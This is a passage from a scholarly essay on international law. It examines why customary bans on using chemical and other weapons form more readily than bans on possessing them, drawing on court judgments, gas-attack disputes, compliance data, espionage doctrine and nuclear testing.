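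The nuclear powers give both kinds of reason for opposing a ban. In a joint statement quoted by Crawford, Britain, France and the United States rejected the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They complained that it offered no answer to North Korea's nuclear programme, which is a worry about rivals that do not disarm. They also credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said that nuclear weapons also deter non-nuclear aggression, a motive that better inspection would not remove.

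Military interest can also limit what others can check. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that inspections that reassure a rival may also show it weaknesses to exploit. A government may therefore keep inspectors out for military reasons even if it is obeying the ban.

### The Soviet change of 1987

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial test of this explanation. According to Crawford, the United States and the Soviet Union had supported an international ban on chemical weapons since the late 1960s, while both owned them. Negotiations intensified after 1968 but had not produced a treaty two decades later. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection, which Crawford calls a major breakthrough. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the General Assembly that verification could be good enough for the United States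 to go ahead with a ban. The two governments agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and 130 states signed the Convention within two days of its opening in January 1993.

This sequence supports the reply based on visibility, since both governments had long said they wanted a ban and agreement came soon after they settled how to check it. But the Cold War was ending in the same years, so the value of a chemical deterrent was probably falling too. The Soviet government may have accepted inspectors because it no longer much wanted the weapons. Earlier declarations of support are also weak evidence of what either side wanted, because neither risked much by favouring a ban while the dispute over inspection blocked it. And because the result was a treaty, the episode is better evidence of why states had refused to give up their stocks than of why possession bans rarely become custom.

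States agreed to ban possession of biological weapons in 1972 without any inspectors, two decades before they agreed to ban possession of chemical weapons with inspectors. Biological weapons were no easier to check. The Polish general who had them added to the Geneva Protocol warned in 1925 that a country could make them more easily and cheaply than gas, and in complete secrecy. The ban on them more likely came first because governments valued them less, and the United States had already given them up on its own. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly kept a large programme, so the fear that rivals would hide weapons was justified, but it did not stop other governments from accepting the ban.

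Better evidence would come from cases in which either inspection or a weapon's military value changed, but not both. If inspection improved while the weapon stayed as useful as before, the owners' acceptance of a ban would mean that the obstacle had been checking, while continued refusal would mean that it had been military interest. Soviet records from before August 1987 could also help, by showing whether officials decided that they could do without the weapons before or after they decided that inspection would let them trust the Americans.

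States now seem to have little military interest in keeping chemical weapons, since none publicly defends having them. Yet a customary ban on possession is at best still forming. If the wish to keep stocks had been the only obstacle, the ban should have become custom more easily. Some governments may secretly still want the weapons, in which case military interest could still explain why the ban has not become custom. A nearly universal treaty may also have left states with little need for a customary rule.

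## The case that the structure of the law explains the difference

Few governments still seem to want chemical weapons, yet customary law has been slow to ban possessing them. This may be because use and possession fall under different branches of international law. The law of war governs what a state does to an enemy, so its customary rules concern the use of weapons. The weapons a state keeps in peacetime fall under the law of disarmament, which states make mainly by treaty. SIPRI wrote in 1973 that bans on possession do not belong to the law of war and raise "quite different" legal problems from bans on use.

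The law on using weapons and the law on possessing them also start from opposite presumptions. SIPRI describes general customary rules that restrict the use of every weapon, even one that no treaty mentions. Under these rules, an army may not use poison, cause superfluous injury or attack civilians. Custom therefore limits how a state may use a new weapon as soon as it exists, but it has no similar set of rules about possessing one.

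### Armaments as a sovereign choice

The main authority for the freedom to own weapons is another passage of the 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and that it proved Nicaragua's aggressive aims. The International Court of Justice (1986) refused to consider the complaint. It held that the only rules limiting a state's level of armaments are those "accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this is true of every state. Earlier in the judgment, it had treated a state's political system and foreign policy in much the same way.

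A state that stays silent while a customary rule forms normally becomes bound by it. Read literally, however, the Court's sentence would free a silent state from any customary limit on its weapons.

The words "or otherwise" allow for some duties that don't come from treaties. *The Core Concepts of International Disarmament Law*, an introductory chapter on the subject, calls disarmament law "mainly treaty-based" but describes two other ways a state can become bound. One is a binding declaration, such as the French president's promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which the Court treated as legally binding in 1974. The other is an order from the UN Security Council, whose authority states accept when they join the United Nations.

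The argument should not rely too heavily on one sentence from the judgment. The sentence concerns the level of a state's armaments, so it may not apply to a ban on a whole type of weapon, and the Court cited no state practice to support it. The United States had confined its legal case to self-defence, so the Court probably decided the point without hearing argument on it. The judgment also predates the Chemical Weapons Convention by seven years.

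The sentence does count against the visibility explanation, though. The United States knew about Nicaragua's build-up and was complaining about it, and the Court still found no rule against it.

The possession bans that existed in the early 1970s fit the Court's principle. SIPRI called the law on possessing chemical weapons "rudimentary". Apart from the new Biological Weapons Convention, it found mainly bans on particular countries, such as those in the peace treaties after both world wars and in West Germany's 1954 renunciation of chemical and biological weapons. These countries had all formally accepted their bans, although the defeated ones had little choice.

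### Deadlines, declarations and inspectors

A state can obey a ban on use immediately by not firing, but a state with thousands of tonnes of nerve agent can't obey a ban on possession immediately, because destroying that much safely takes years. The Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations, timetable and inspections cover the years until destruction is complete. Crawford notes that a state that owns chemical weapons must include a general plan for destroying them in its declaration.

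This work needs a permanent organisation with staff and a way to take decisions. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, a Nonproliferation eLearning teaching unit, reports that eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons certified the destruction of the last declared weapons on 7 July 2023, 26 years after the Convention took effect.

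This could not have been done through customary law. States can settle on a number through practice, as they did with the 12-nautical-mile limit of the territorial sea, but practice alone cannot provide inspectors or extend a deadline for a country that falls behind. A customary ban on possession that formed while states still had stockpiles would also have put all those states in breach immediately, with no lawful period for destroying the weapons.

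Crawford thinks the lack of such arrangements has held back nuclear disarmament. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its parties to negotiate towards disarmament, but it sets no dates and creates no oversight body. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons leaves its parties to designate an authority to verify that owners have given up their weapons. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions, because the nuclear powers also want to keep their weapons and might have rejected any timetable.

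North Korea shows how much inspection depends on consent. When it left the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1994, the agency maintained that their inspection agreement was still binding. But after North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, the agency could no longer monitor the country's nuclear material. A customary duty to disarm would not even have given inspectors a right to enter.

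### Can a ban on possession pass the Court's test?

Even if the detailed duties have to stay in a treaty, the basic ban on possession might still become custom. The usual test for whether a treaty rule can become custom comes from the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, along a line where every point is equally far from both coasts. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 convention that contained this rule, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had since become custom.

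The Court accepted that this can happen, but only if the rule has a "fundamentally norm-creating character", so that it could serve as the basis of a general rule of law. It doubted that the equidistance rule had this character, because the rule applied only if the neighbours failed to agree on a boundary, it had an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was disputed, and the convention let parties make reservations to it. The Court also looked for wide participation in the treaty and for consistent practice that states followed out of a sense of legal duty. It found too little of either and rejected the argument.

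Fortin (2016), in *Prohibition prescrite au sous-paragraphe b de l'article premier*, applied this test to the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on use. She concluded that the ban is norm-creating and has become custom in both peace and war, partly because the Convention allows no reservations, parties can recommend collective measures against a violator, and each party must enforce the rules through national measures. All three features also apply to the ban on possession.

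| What the Court considered | Equidistance rule (1958) | Ban on using chemical weapons (1993) | Ban on possessing them (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty stand on its own? | No, agreement comes first | Yes | Yes |
| Is its scope clear? | No, the exception is disputed | Mostly | Clear for munitions, less so for ordinary chemicals |
| Can parties make reservations? | Yes | No | No |
| How many states take part? | Too few | 193 | 193 |

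One of Fortin's reasons does favour the ban on use. She regards the bans on development and stockpiling as secondary because their purpose is to prevent use. But the Court objected in 1969 that equidistance applied only after negotiations had failed, whereas the ban on possession applies in all circumstances. A rule can also serve a further purpose and still be a general rule.

The ban on possession is less clear than the ban on use. The Arms Control Law blog post *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so that it also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet. The same definition applies to both bans, but a chemical's purpose is usually clear from an attack and not from a tank of chlorine, so this part of the structural explanation depends on visibility. The difficulty is limited, because the definition, as the ICRC summarises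 it, has a separate category for munitions designed to harm people by releasing toxic chemicals, which makes a shell filled with sarin a chemical weapon whether or not anyone fires it.

The Geneva Protocol's older ban on use would do worse on some of these points than the modern ban on possession. Many states joined the Protocol with reservations, and they disagreed about whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. Yet Fortin reports that in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found the Protocol norm-creating, in the case of a Dutch businessman who had sold Iraq hundreds of tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas. If the ban on use can pass the test, the wording of the ban on possession probably isn't what keeps it from becoming custom.

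The rest of the test depends on which part of the 1969 judgment one stresses. The Court said that very wide participation might be enough by itself if it included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. Both bans have a good claim on that basis, with 193 parties that include all eight declared owners. But the Court also refused to infer custom from the conduct of states that were applying the treaty, and it would not guess at the motives of other states. France, for example, did not sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but passed its own law against making or possessing the weapons. That law was practice by a state outside the treaty, but it doesn't show that France thought international law required it.

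On this stricter view, the Chemical Weapons Convention is weak evidence that either ban is customary, and the case for the ban on use is stronger mainly because older evidence supports it.

### Poison and war crimes

Much of that older evidence concerns poison. The rule against it is probably the oldest ban on a means of combat in international law, according to a source Crawford cites. The Brussels Declaration of 1874 called the use of poison "especially forbidden", and the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 prohibited it. Lawyers generally agree that the 1907 Regulations are customary law, as the Nuremberg tribunal held. Crawford thinks this long history allowed a customary ban on chemical weapons to emerge and helped the 1993 Convention succeed.

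Apart from those that victors imposed on defeated countries, bans on possession started about a century after bans on use. If this head start fully explained the difference in customary status, the difference should shrink as possession bans get older. Crawford saw growing support for a customary ban on possessing chemical weapons, which fits that prediction. But the head start cannot explain why governments in 1874 wrote a rule about using poison and none about storing it.

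Criminal law has strengthened bans on use more than bans on possession. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use poison, poisoned weapons or poisonous gases, but not to possess them. A prosecutor can connect an attack to a date, a set of victims and the commander who ordered it, whereas a national stockpile may be the work of hundreds of officials over several decades.

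This difference is real but easy to overstate. National courts routinely convict people of possessing guns and drugs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to enforce its ban on possession at home. The Rome Statute's drafters were listing serious violations of the laws of war, so they had little reason to include peacetime stockpiles. The Statute therefore reinforces the division between use and possession more than it explains it.

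### What the structure leaves unexplained

A ban on possession can be simple even though disarmament needs complicated arrangements. In NTI's summary of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one clause covers the duty not to possess the weapons and another covers the duty not to use them. The possession clause is longer only because it lists the ways of getting and keeping a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned possession since 1975 without inspectors. Customary law could likewise contain the basic ban on possession and leave inspections to a treaty, as it already does for use.

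Defenders of the structural explanation can still argue that owners needed time to destroy their stocks. That argument was strong in 1993, but it has been much weaker since the last declared chemical weapons were destroyed in 2023. If the need for a transition was the main obstacle to a customary ban on possession, such a ban should now form more easily.

The division between the two bodies of law has also become less strict. According to Fortin, the lawyer Henri Meyrowitz argued in the 1960s that disarmament law applied only in peacetime. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies in both peace and war, and it bans use and possession in the same article. Fortin argues that separate legal categories no longer make sense for the ban on use. Custom may take longer than treaties to reflect this change, but the categories can hardly be a permanent barrier.

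The law may focus on conduct because that was what armies could see. Rules that grew out of battle would naturally concern the weapons an enemy fired rather than those it kept in its depots. This is a conjecture about the origins of the law of war, but the Washington conference of 1921–22 offers some support for it. Governments there favoured a rule about use partly because research was difficult to supervise.

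The freedom to arm is harder to trace to secrecy, since the Court upheld it for a build-up that was publicly known. It more likely comes from military interest, because a government that fears invasion will not want other states to decide which weapons it may own. Whatever its origin, the presumption that states may arm now has some force of its own, because anyone who claims that custom forbids possessing a weapon has to address the 1986 judgment, even if no government wants the weapon and everyone can see who has it.

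## Does a ban on use depend on the use being seen?

If visibility explains why bans on use become custom, such bans should be weak or disputed wherever states can break them secretly or plausibly deny breaking them. The other two explanations do not predict this, since military interest predicts weak bans on valuable weapons and the structure of the law predicts strong bans on any conduct in war, hidden or not. Two tests are the disputed gas attacks since the late 1970s and states' use of spying and covert force.

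### Disputed gas attacks

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops during the war of 1980 to 1988. Morrow (2009) dates Iraq's first violation to October 1983 in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, draft chapters of a book on why armies obey the laws of war. In March 1988 a gas attack on Halabja in northern Iraq killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, according to *Crossing the red line* (2019), an article on the legal response to gas attacks in Syria. That August the UN Security Council condemned the use of gas in the war but did not say outright who was responsible. Iraq had denied using gas for years. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it but said that Iran had used gas first. He was in effect claiming retaliation, and so conceding that using gas needs a special excuse.

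In the "yellow rain" dispute, nobody established that an attack had happened. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Much of the evidence came from refugees, who described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. The Soviet government denied the charge, and UN experts could not confirm it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later argued that the yellow substance was bee droppings.

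The governments in this dispute argued about the facts, and neither claimed toxin weapons were lawful. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate possible breaches of the Geneva Protocol "or of the relevant rules of customary international law". The vote was not unanimous, as *Crossing the red line* notes, but the Assembly repeated almost the same words in 1987. Governments could therefore put a customary ban on record while they disagreed about whether anyone had broken it.

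In Syria, each side blamed the other for the same attack. In March 2013 the Syrian government told the UN that terrorists had fired a rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, killing 25 people. France, Britain and the United States also reported the incident, and in June the United States said that government forces had used sarin there. The United States blamed the Syrian government again nine days after the much larger attack on Ghouta that August. A UN mission confirmed within four weeks of the Ghouta attack that someone had used sarin, but its task did not include identifying who.

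In 2015 the Security Council created a joint inquiry with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. According to *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, a chapter on whether the ban binds armed groups, the inquiry found that Syrian forces had used chlorine at three places in 2014 and 2015, and that the Syrian air force had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then blocked an extension of the inquiry.

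The most recent dispute concerns CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare but allows police to use. Ukraine gave the OPCW samples from a trench near the village of Illinka, where it reported an attack on 20 September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Two laboratories found CS in a grenade and in the soil, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2024). The OPCW (2025) later examined samples from three more incidents that October. It did not name a user because its mandate did not cover where the grenades came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

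In November 2026, Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page Ukrainian report, saying it rested on a fabricated Telegram post.

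International investigators have usually confirmed an attack much sooner than they have named the attacker.

| Attack | International body confirms gas | International body names the user |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's attacks on Iran, from October 1983 | March 1984 | March 1986 |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | September 2013 | Not in the UN mission's reports |
| Talmenes, Syria, April 2014 | August 2014 | August 2014 (UN human rights commission), 2016 (joint inquiry) |
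| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | June 2017 | October 2017 |
| Illinka, September 2024 | November 2024 | Not by early December 2026 |

Sometimes investigators cannot even confirm that a weapon was used. In 1992 UN experts received no evidence to support a claim that Armenia had used chemical weapons in Azerbaijan, and they could not tell whether rebels in Mozambique had used them.

### Agreement on the rule, disagreement about the culprit

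Difficulty in attributing attacks has not put the ban itself in dispute. According to *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, governments have agreed in several international bodies, without dissent, that any use of chemical weapons is illegal, whoever is responsible. They agree much less when a text names a culprit. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, on a decision about Syria's possession and use of the weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

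A condemnation that names nobody is still evidence of *opinio juris*, but it is weak evidence, because a government can support it without offending an ally. A counter-accusation is better evidence than a bare denial. When Syria complained to the UN about gas at Khan al-Asal, it was asking others to treat such an attack as a serious wrong, even though it had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia's accusations against Ukraine are weaker evidence of custom, because both countries belong to the Convention and may have only the treaty in mind.

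These cases count against the simple prediction that deniable conduct produces disputed custom. But the ban on gas was already decades old by 1980, so they mainly show that an established rule can survive deniable breaches. They leave open whether such a rule could form while most breaches stayed deniable. The gas attacks of the First World War, which preceded the Geneva Protocol, were open and on a huge scale. Morrow recounts that Germany argued its chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 was lawful because the gas came from cylinders and the existing treaty covered only projectiles.

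### How often armies obey

Famous attacks are a poor guide to compliance, because they leave out the wars in which nobody used gas. Morrow and a team of assistants tried to count wars with and without gas attacks. They took the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and divided each into pairs of enemies that fought each other. Using histories and press reports, they scored each side's conduct towards the other on nine subjects. The scores reflect how serious, frequent and clearly illegal the violations were, and how far the central authorities were responsible for them.

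The table gives Morrow's figures for eight of the subjects. It leaves out declarations of war, which allow no reply in kind.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side violated | Both sides violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 (23%) | 9 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 (62%) | 15 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 (75%) | 27 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 (76%) | 16 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 (93%) | 62 |
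| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 (97%) | 40 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 (97%) | 29 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 (98%) | 79 |

Part of the gap comes from how Morrow handled missing information. If the specialist histories mentioned no use of gas by one side, he scored that side as fully compliant. He did this even for sides that owned no gas, assuming they could have acquired some. But if he knew nothing about how a side treated civilians or prisoners, he assumed it had committed some violations. Morrow defends the gas assumption by arguing that others have investigated gas allegations thoroughly. He also reports that his main statistical patterns held when he dropped the cases with assumed scores.

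The ranking does not match how easily outsiders can see a violation. The bombing of a city is at least as public as a gas attack, but at least one side broke the standards on bombing in three-quarters of the pairs. Morrow attributes the ranking to how much central control there is over violations. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner against orders, but soldiers can use gas only if commanders have issued it. The abstract of his article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) also reports that compliance falls as individuals have more scope to commit violations.

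Central control does help the enemy tell whether a violation was government policy. When a prisoner dies, the enemy may not know whether the government ordered the killing or a soldier disobeyed. A gas attack leaves less doubt, so the enemy knows better how to respond. This supports a narrower version of the visibility explanation, in which it matters most that the enemy can see who made the decision.

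The figures also complicate the idea that fear of retaliation keeps the ban in place. In 14 of the 23 pairs in which either side used chemical or biological weapons, only one did. That is a larger share than for prisoners or civilians. It suggests that governments have often used gas against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, as Japan did in China from 1937, a pattern that military interest explains better than visibility does.

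But a rule can be customary even if it is often broken. Customary law also forbids attacks on civilians, yet someone mistreated civilians in nearly every pair. Governments hide, deny or excuse such conduct more often than they claim a right to it. Many of the violations were also limited. Across all the subjects, 73 per cent of the 947 cases that Morrow scored from evidence fell into his two highest levels of compliance.

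### Conduct that is secret by design

A gas attack leaves casualties even if the attacker denies it, whereas successful spying may leave no trace. No general rule of international law forbids spying in peacetime, but spies may have to violate a country's territory, airspace or embassies. Many lawyers argue that customary law excuses these violations because almost every state spies. Navarrete and Buchan (2019) reject that view in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*.

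Navarrete and Buchan argue that custom develops when one state acts as though it has a right and others accept the claim or object to it. A state that acts in secret makes no claim for others to answer. A state that opposed the supposed right could not become a persistent objector, because it would not know when to object. They conclude that secret spying does not count as state practice unless someone discloses it.

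They add that governments rarely give a legal defense of operations that have been exposed. Some governments deny the operations, refuse to confirm or deny them, or call them mistakes. Others justify them on non-legal grounds. So even where the practice is known, *opinio juris* is missing.

Navarrete and Buchan accept that spying is very common. Nicaragua complained of 996 American overflights in ten months of 1984. After Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence files in 2013, President Obama said that the United States would keep gathering information about other governments' intentions, as every other country's intelligence services do. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, a two-part summary of their argument on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, treats such public admissions as state practice but finds too few of them to create a customary rule. The leak would not count unless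 the government acknowledged the conduct.

This argument that hidden spying cannot create a right to spy also implies that hidden gas attacks cannot create a right to use gas. Secret breaches may therefore weaken an established ban less than open ones do, provided that enough of the remaining practice supports the ban.

Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, makes a related point about covert force, which a government does not publicly acknowledge (*Black Holes and Open Secrets*, abstract reprinted in Anderson 2015). She suggests that a covert violation may damage a rule less than an open one, because the state gives up any claim to have set a precedent. But she also thinks that unacknowledged conduct weakens the law by making people doubt that the rule binds anyone, and that the rule may eventually fall into disuse.

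Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* reprints her opening example, a strike in East Africa that kills someone with links to a terrorist group. The press suspects the United States, others suspect a local proxy for another government, and nobody admits to it. Other governments cannot tell whether the strike was a lawful use of force or a violation they should protest. One such strike probably does little harm to the law, but a long series that everyone attributes to the same government could make the rule look optional.

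### Known, acknowledged or both

Lawyers disagree about how public a state's practice must be to count toward customary law. In *Publicity in International Law-Making*, a book on covert force, Aronsson-Storrier compares three existing tests and proposes a stricter one. The International Law Association, listed in the table, is a body of international lawyers that published a report on custom in 2000.

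| Test | Who has to know | Does the state have to acknowledge the act? |
|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission | Other states | Not required |
| International Law Association | The public | Probably, and with a legal justification, if others discover a secret act |
| ICRC study | At least one other state or a relevant international organisation | Not separately required |
| Aronsson-Storrier | The public | Yes |

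A confidential message to the ICRC would satisfy the ICRC test, but Aronsson-Storrier objects that other states would then have no chance to react. She argues that publicity serves two purposes. It lets others learn of an act and respond, which a leak can achieve. It also communicates how the acting state understands the law, which usually requires the state to admit the act and defend it. She does not treat secrecy as an admission that an act was illegal, since governments also hide lawful operations for strategic, diplomatic or trade reasons.

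Aronsson-Storrier's test favours the ban on gas in the case of Syria. The Syrian government's gas attacks became widely known, but it never acknowledged them, so they do not count as practice in favour of using gas. Other governments condemned the attacks openly, so their statements do count. But such a strict test can exclude the conduct that least fits the supposed rule. Aronsson-Storrier herself observes that reports of covert operations expose the hypocrisy in customary law that relies heavily on what states say.

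### The case for counting open secrets

Other lawyers think a practice everyone knows about should count even if governments will not discuss particular cases. Navarrete and Buchan quote several of them. Catherine Lotrionte describes espionage as a "publicly recognized form of state activity", and Gary Brown and Keira Poellet call it an open secret. Ashley Deeks points out that states spied on one another before and after they adopted the UN Charter. In her view, this undercuts the claim that the customary rules protecting sovereignty ever prohibited spying. Her argument is harder to answer than the others, because if the rules never covered spying, no spy needs to claim an exception.

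Michael Schmitt makes a similar argument about states that copy data from foreign computers. He doubts that the practice violates sovereignty because it is so common and legal protest against it is so muted. The second part of the post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog replies that silence about spying often fails to meet the Commission's conditions for treating silence as acceptance. Victims often do not know they have been spied on, and states that see others being spied on may have no reason to comment.

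This reply works well for undiscovered operations, but less well for those that victims find and complain about without calling them illegal. General awareness that everyone spies is weak evidence, because no government can protest against an operation it has not identified. Repeated silence about identified operations is much better evidence. The record after Snowden is mixed, since several governments did say that the United States had broken international law.

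The dispute makes little difference to the ban on gas. If open secrets count, so do governments' responses to them, and governments have repeatedly called gas attacks illegal. The two views give different results mainly when conduct becomes known and governments don't say whether it was legal.

### Victims, governments and the public

Victims usually know about an attack before anyone else, and their knowledge can be enough to deter a state that fears retaliation. Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, on any subject in his data, the other side had a 95 per cent chance of committing one of its own within a month. Some of these second violations may not have been retaliation, but their speed suggests that armies do not wait for an international inquiry before responding.

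For a ban to become customary law, other governments must also know about the use, since attacks known only to the two enemies are little evidence of what states in general accept as law. Those governments can declare an attack illegal without agreeing on who carried it out, but they need to know who did to impose sanctions or put someone on trial. Attribution therefore matters more to the claim about incentives than to the claim about evidence.

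Whether the public has to know about a weapon's use depends on which test one accepts. Public knowledge at least makes it harder for governments to stay silent. When they do stay silent, journalists, campaigners and scholars may debate the law instead, as Aronsson-Storrier observes, but their opinions are not state practice.

A ban on use is much harder to uphold when even the victim does not realise an attack has happened. Perina notes that victims of cyberattacks, which AI systems can now help to carry out, may not notice the damage for years. Until then, the victim cannot retaliate and no government has anything to condemn, so a ban on such attacks would face much the same lack of evidence as a ban on secret stockpiles.

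## Do weapons and tests that everyone can see become banned by custom?

Governments cannot condemn a secret stockpile or an unnoticed cyberattack. If secrecy is what prevents customary bans on such conduct, these bans should form more easily on weapons that states hold openly and on tests that sensors detect around the world. We can check this prediction against nuclear arsenals, nuclear explosions and missile attacks on satellites, and against cases in which a hidden weapon was discovered, which show what happens to a ban when possession becomes visible.

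### Weapons on display

Eight of the nine states with nuclear weapons have announced that they have them, while Israel neither confirms nor denies it. Owners parade their missiles and publish the conditions under which they might fire them and the cost of new weapons systems. Crawford cites a British estimate of £31 billion for four new submarines. Under the New START treaty of 2011, the United States and Russia agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, and until 2020 their inspectors visited each other's bases to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

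Visibility has not produced a customary ban on owning nuclear weapons, so it cannot be enough to create one. It has mainly made the owners' legal position easier to see. Crawford notes that after 122 states adopted the text of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan all stated that it did not contribute to customary law. A government that says this at the outset has a good claim to be a persistent objector if a customary rule ever forms.

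Most governments want nuclear weapons abolished eventually, but a government can vote for that and still think that owning them is lawful today. On 3 December 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a Japanese resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026).

More than 180 states without nuclear weapons have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make any, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. Outsiders can probably confirm this abstention better than abstention from any other weapon. If visibility were enough to make a ban customary, a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons should exist by now. But when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, governments disagreed about whether the treaty still bound it, and from 2006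 they relied on orders from the UN Security Council. The treaty's status and the Council's orders would not have mattered so much if custom had already forbidden North Korea to build a bomb.

Practice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is poor support for a customary rule that bans every state from possessing nuclear weapons. The treaty already explains why its parties abstain, and it recognises five nuclear-weapon states without setting a date for them to disarm.

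### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

A nuclear test, like a gas attack, is an event, and usually happens at a known site on the tester's own territory. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, more than half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Explosions in the atmosphere also spread fallout across borders, which gives other governments a reason to protest.

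The first treaty against nuclear testing covered only the kinds of test that could be reliably detected. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Visibility could explain this exception, but so could military interest, because the ban did little to limit its parties' weapons development. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a post by a physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, points out that all the nuclear-weapon states went on developing new weapons by testing underground.

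France and China stayed outside the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its tests in the South Pacific. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the Court left open whether such tests broke customary law. It held, by nine votes to six, that France's public promise to stop had already given Australia what it wanted. Four dissenting judges, Onyeama, Dillard and two colleagues, stressed in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia's basic request was for a declaration that the tests were illegal, partly because they broke customary law.

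In separate opinions in 1974, Judge Gros objected that Australia had approved of and taken part in earlier British and American atmospheric tests, so it could not call the same conduct illegal when France did it. Judge Petrén thought China's recent tests were enough to disprove a customary ban. Both relied on publicly known conduct. The visibility of atmospheric tests therefore counted against a customary ban at the time, because the public record showed many governments carrying them out or tolerating them.

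France later moved its tests underground, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then, but only underground. North Korea never joined the 1963 treaty, so that treaty cannot explain its choice, though it had reasons other than law to avoid fallout over its own population. After 46 years without an atmospheric test, a customary ban is quite plausible, but no international court has confirmed one.

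### Underground tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. It will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, though Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th state recently ratified the treaty.

The treaty's monitoring network already works. According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, 307 of 337 planned facilities were certified by February 2026. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A second CTBTO statement (2026) puts this at roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and adds that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

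Almost every country that has tested nuclear weapons has stopped. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, dates the last explosion at a Russian test site to 1990, the last American test to 1992 and the last Chinese and French tests to 1996. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2017. In October 2025 the General Assembly backed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the halt to testing by 168 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Pakistan voted in favour, although it has never signed the treaty.

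Some lawyers conclude that a complete ban on nuclear tests is already customary law. *India and a Customary Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban* reports their view but argues that, even if they are right, India is exempt as a persistent objector. Rietiker (2017) was less sure that such a rule exists, and wrote in *The (Il?)legality of Nuclear Weapons Tests Under International Law* of a "possible legal gap" that the treaty's entry into force would fill.

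Governments' statements about testing favour the doubters. Governments usually describe their restraint as a moratorium, a policy they can end. When the Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, it demanded that both countries stop testing but did not say that they had broken customary law. The United States cast the only vote against the 2025 resolution, explaining that it could not support calls to ratify the treaty because it was not seeking to do so.

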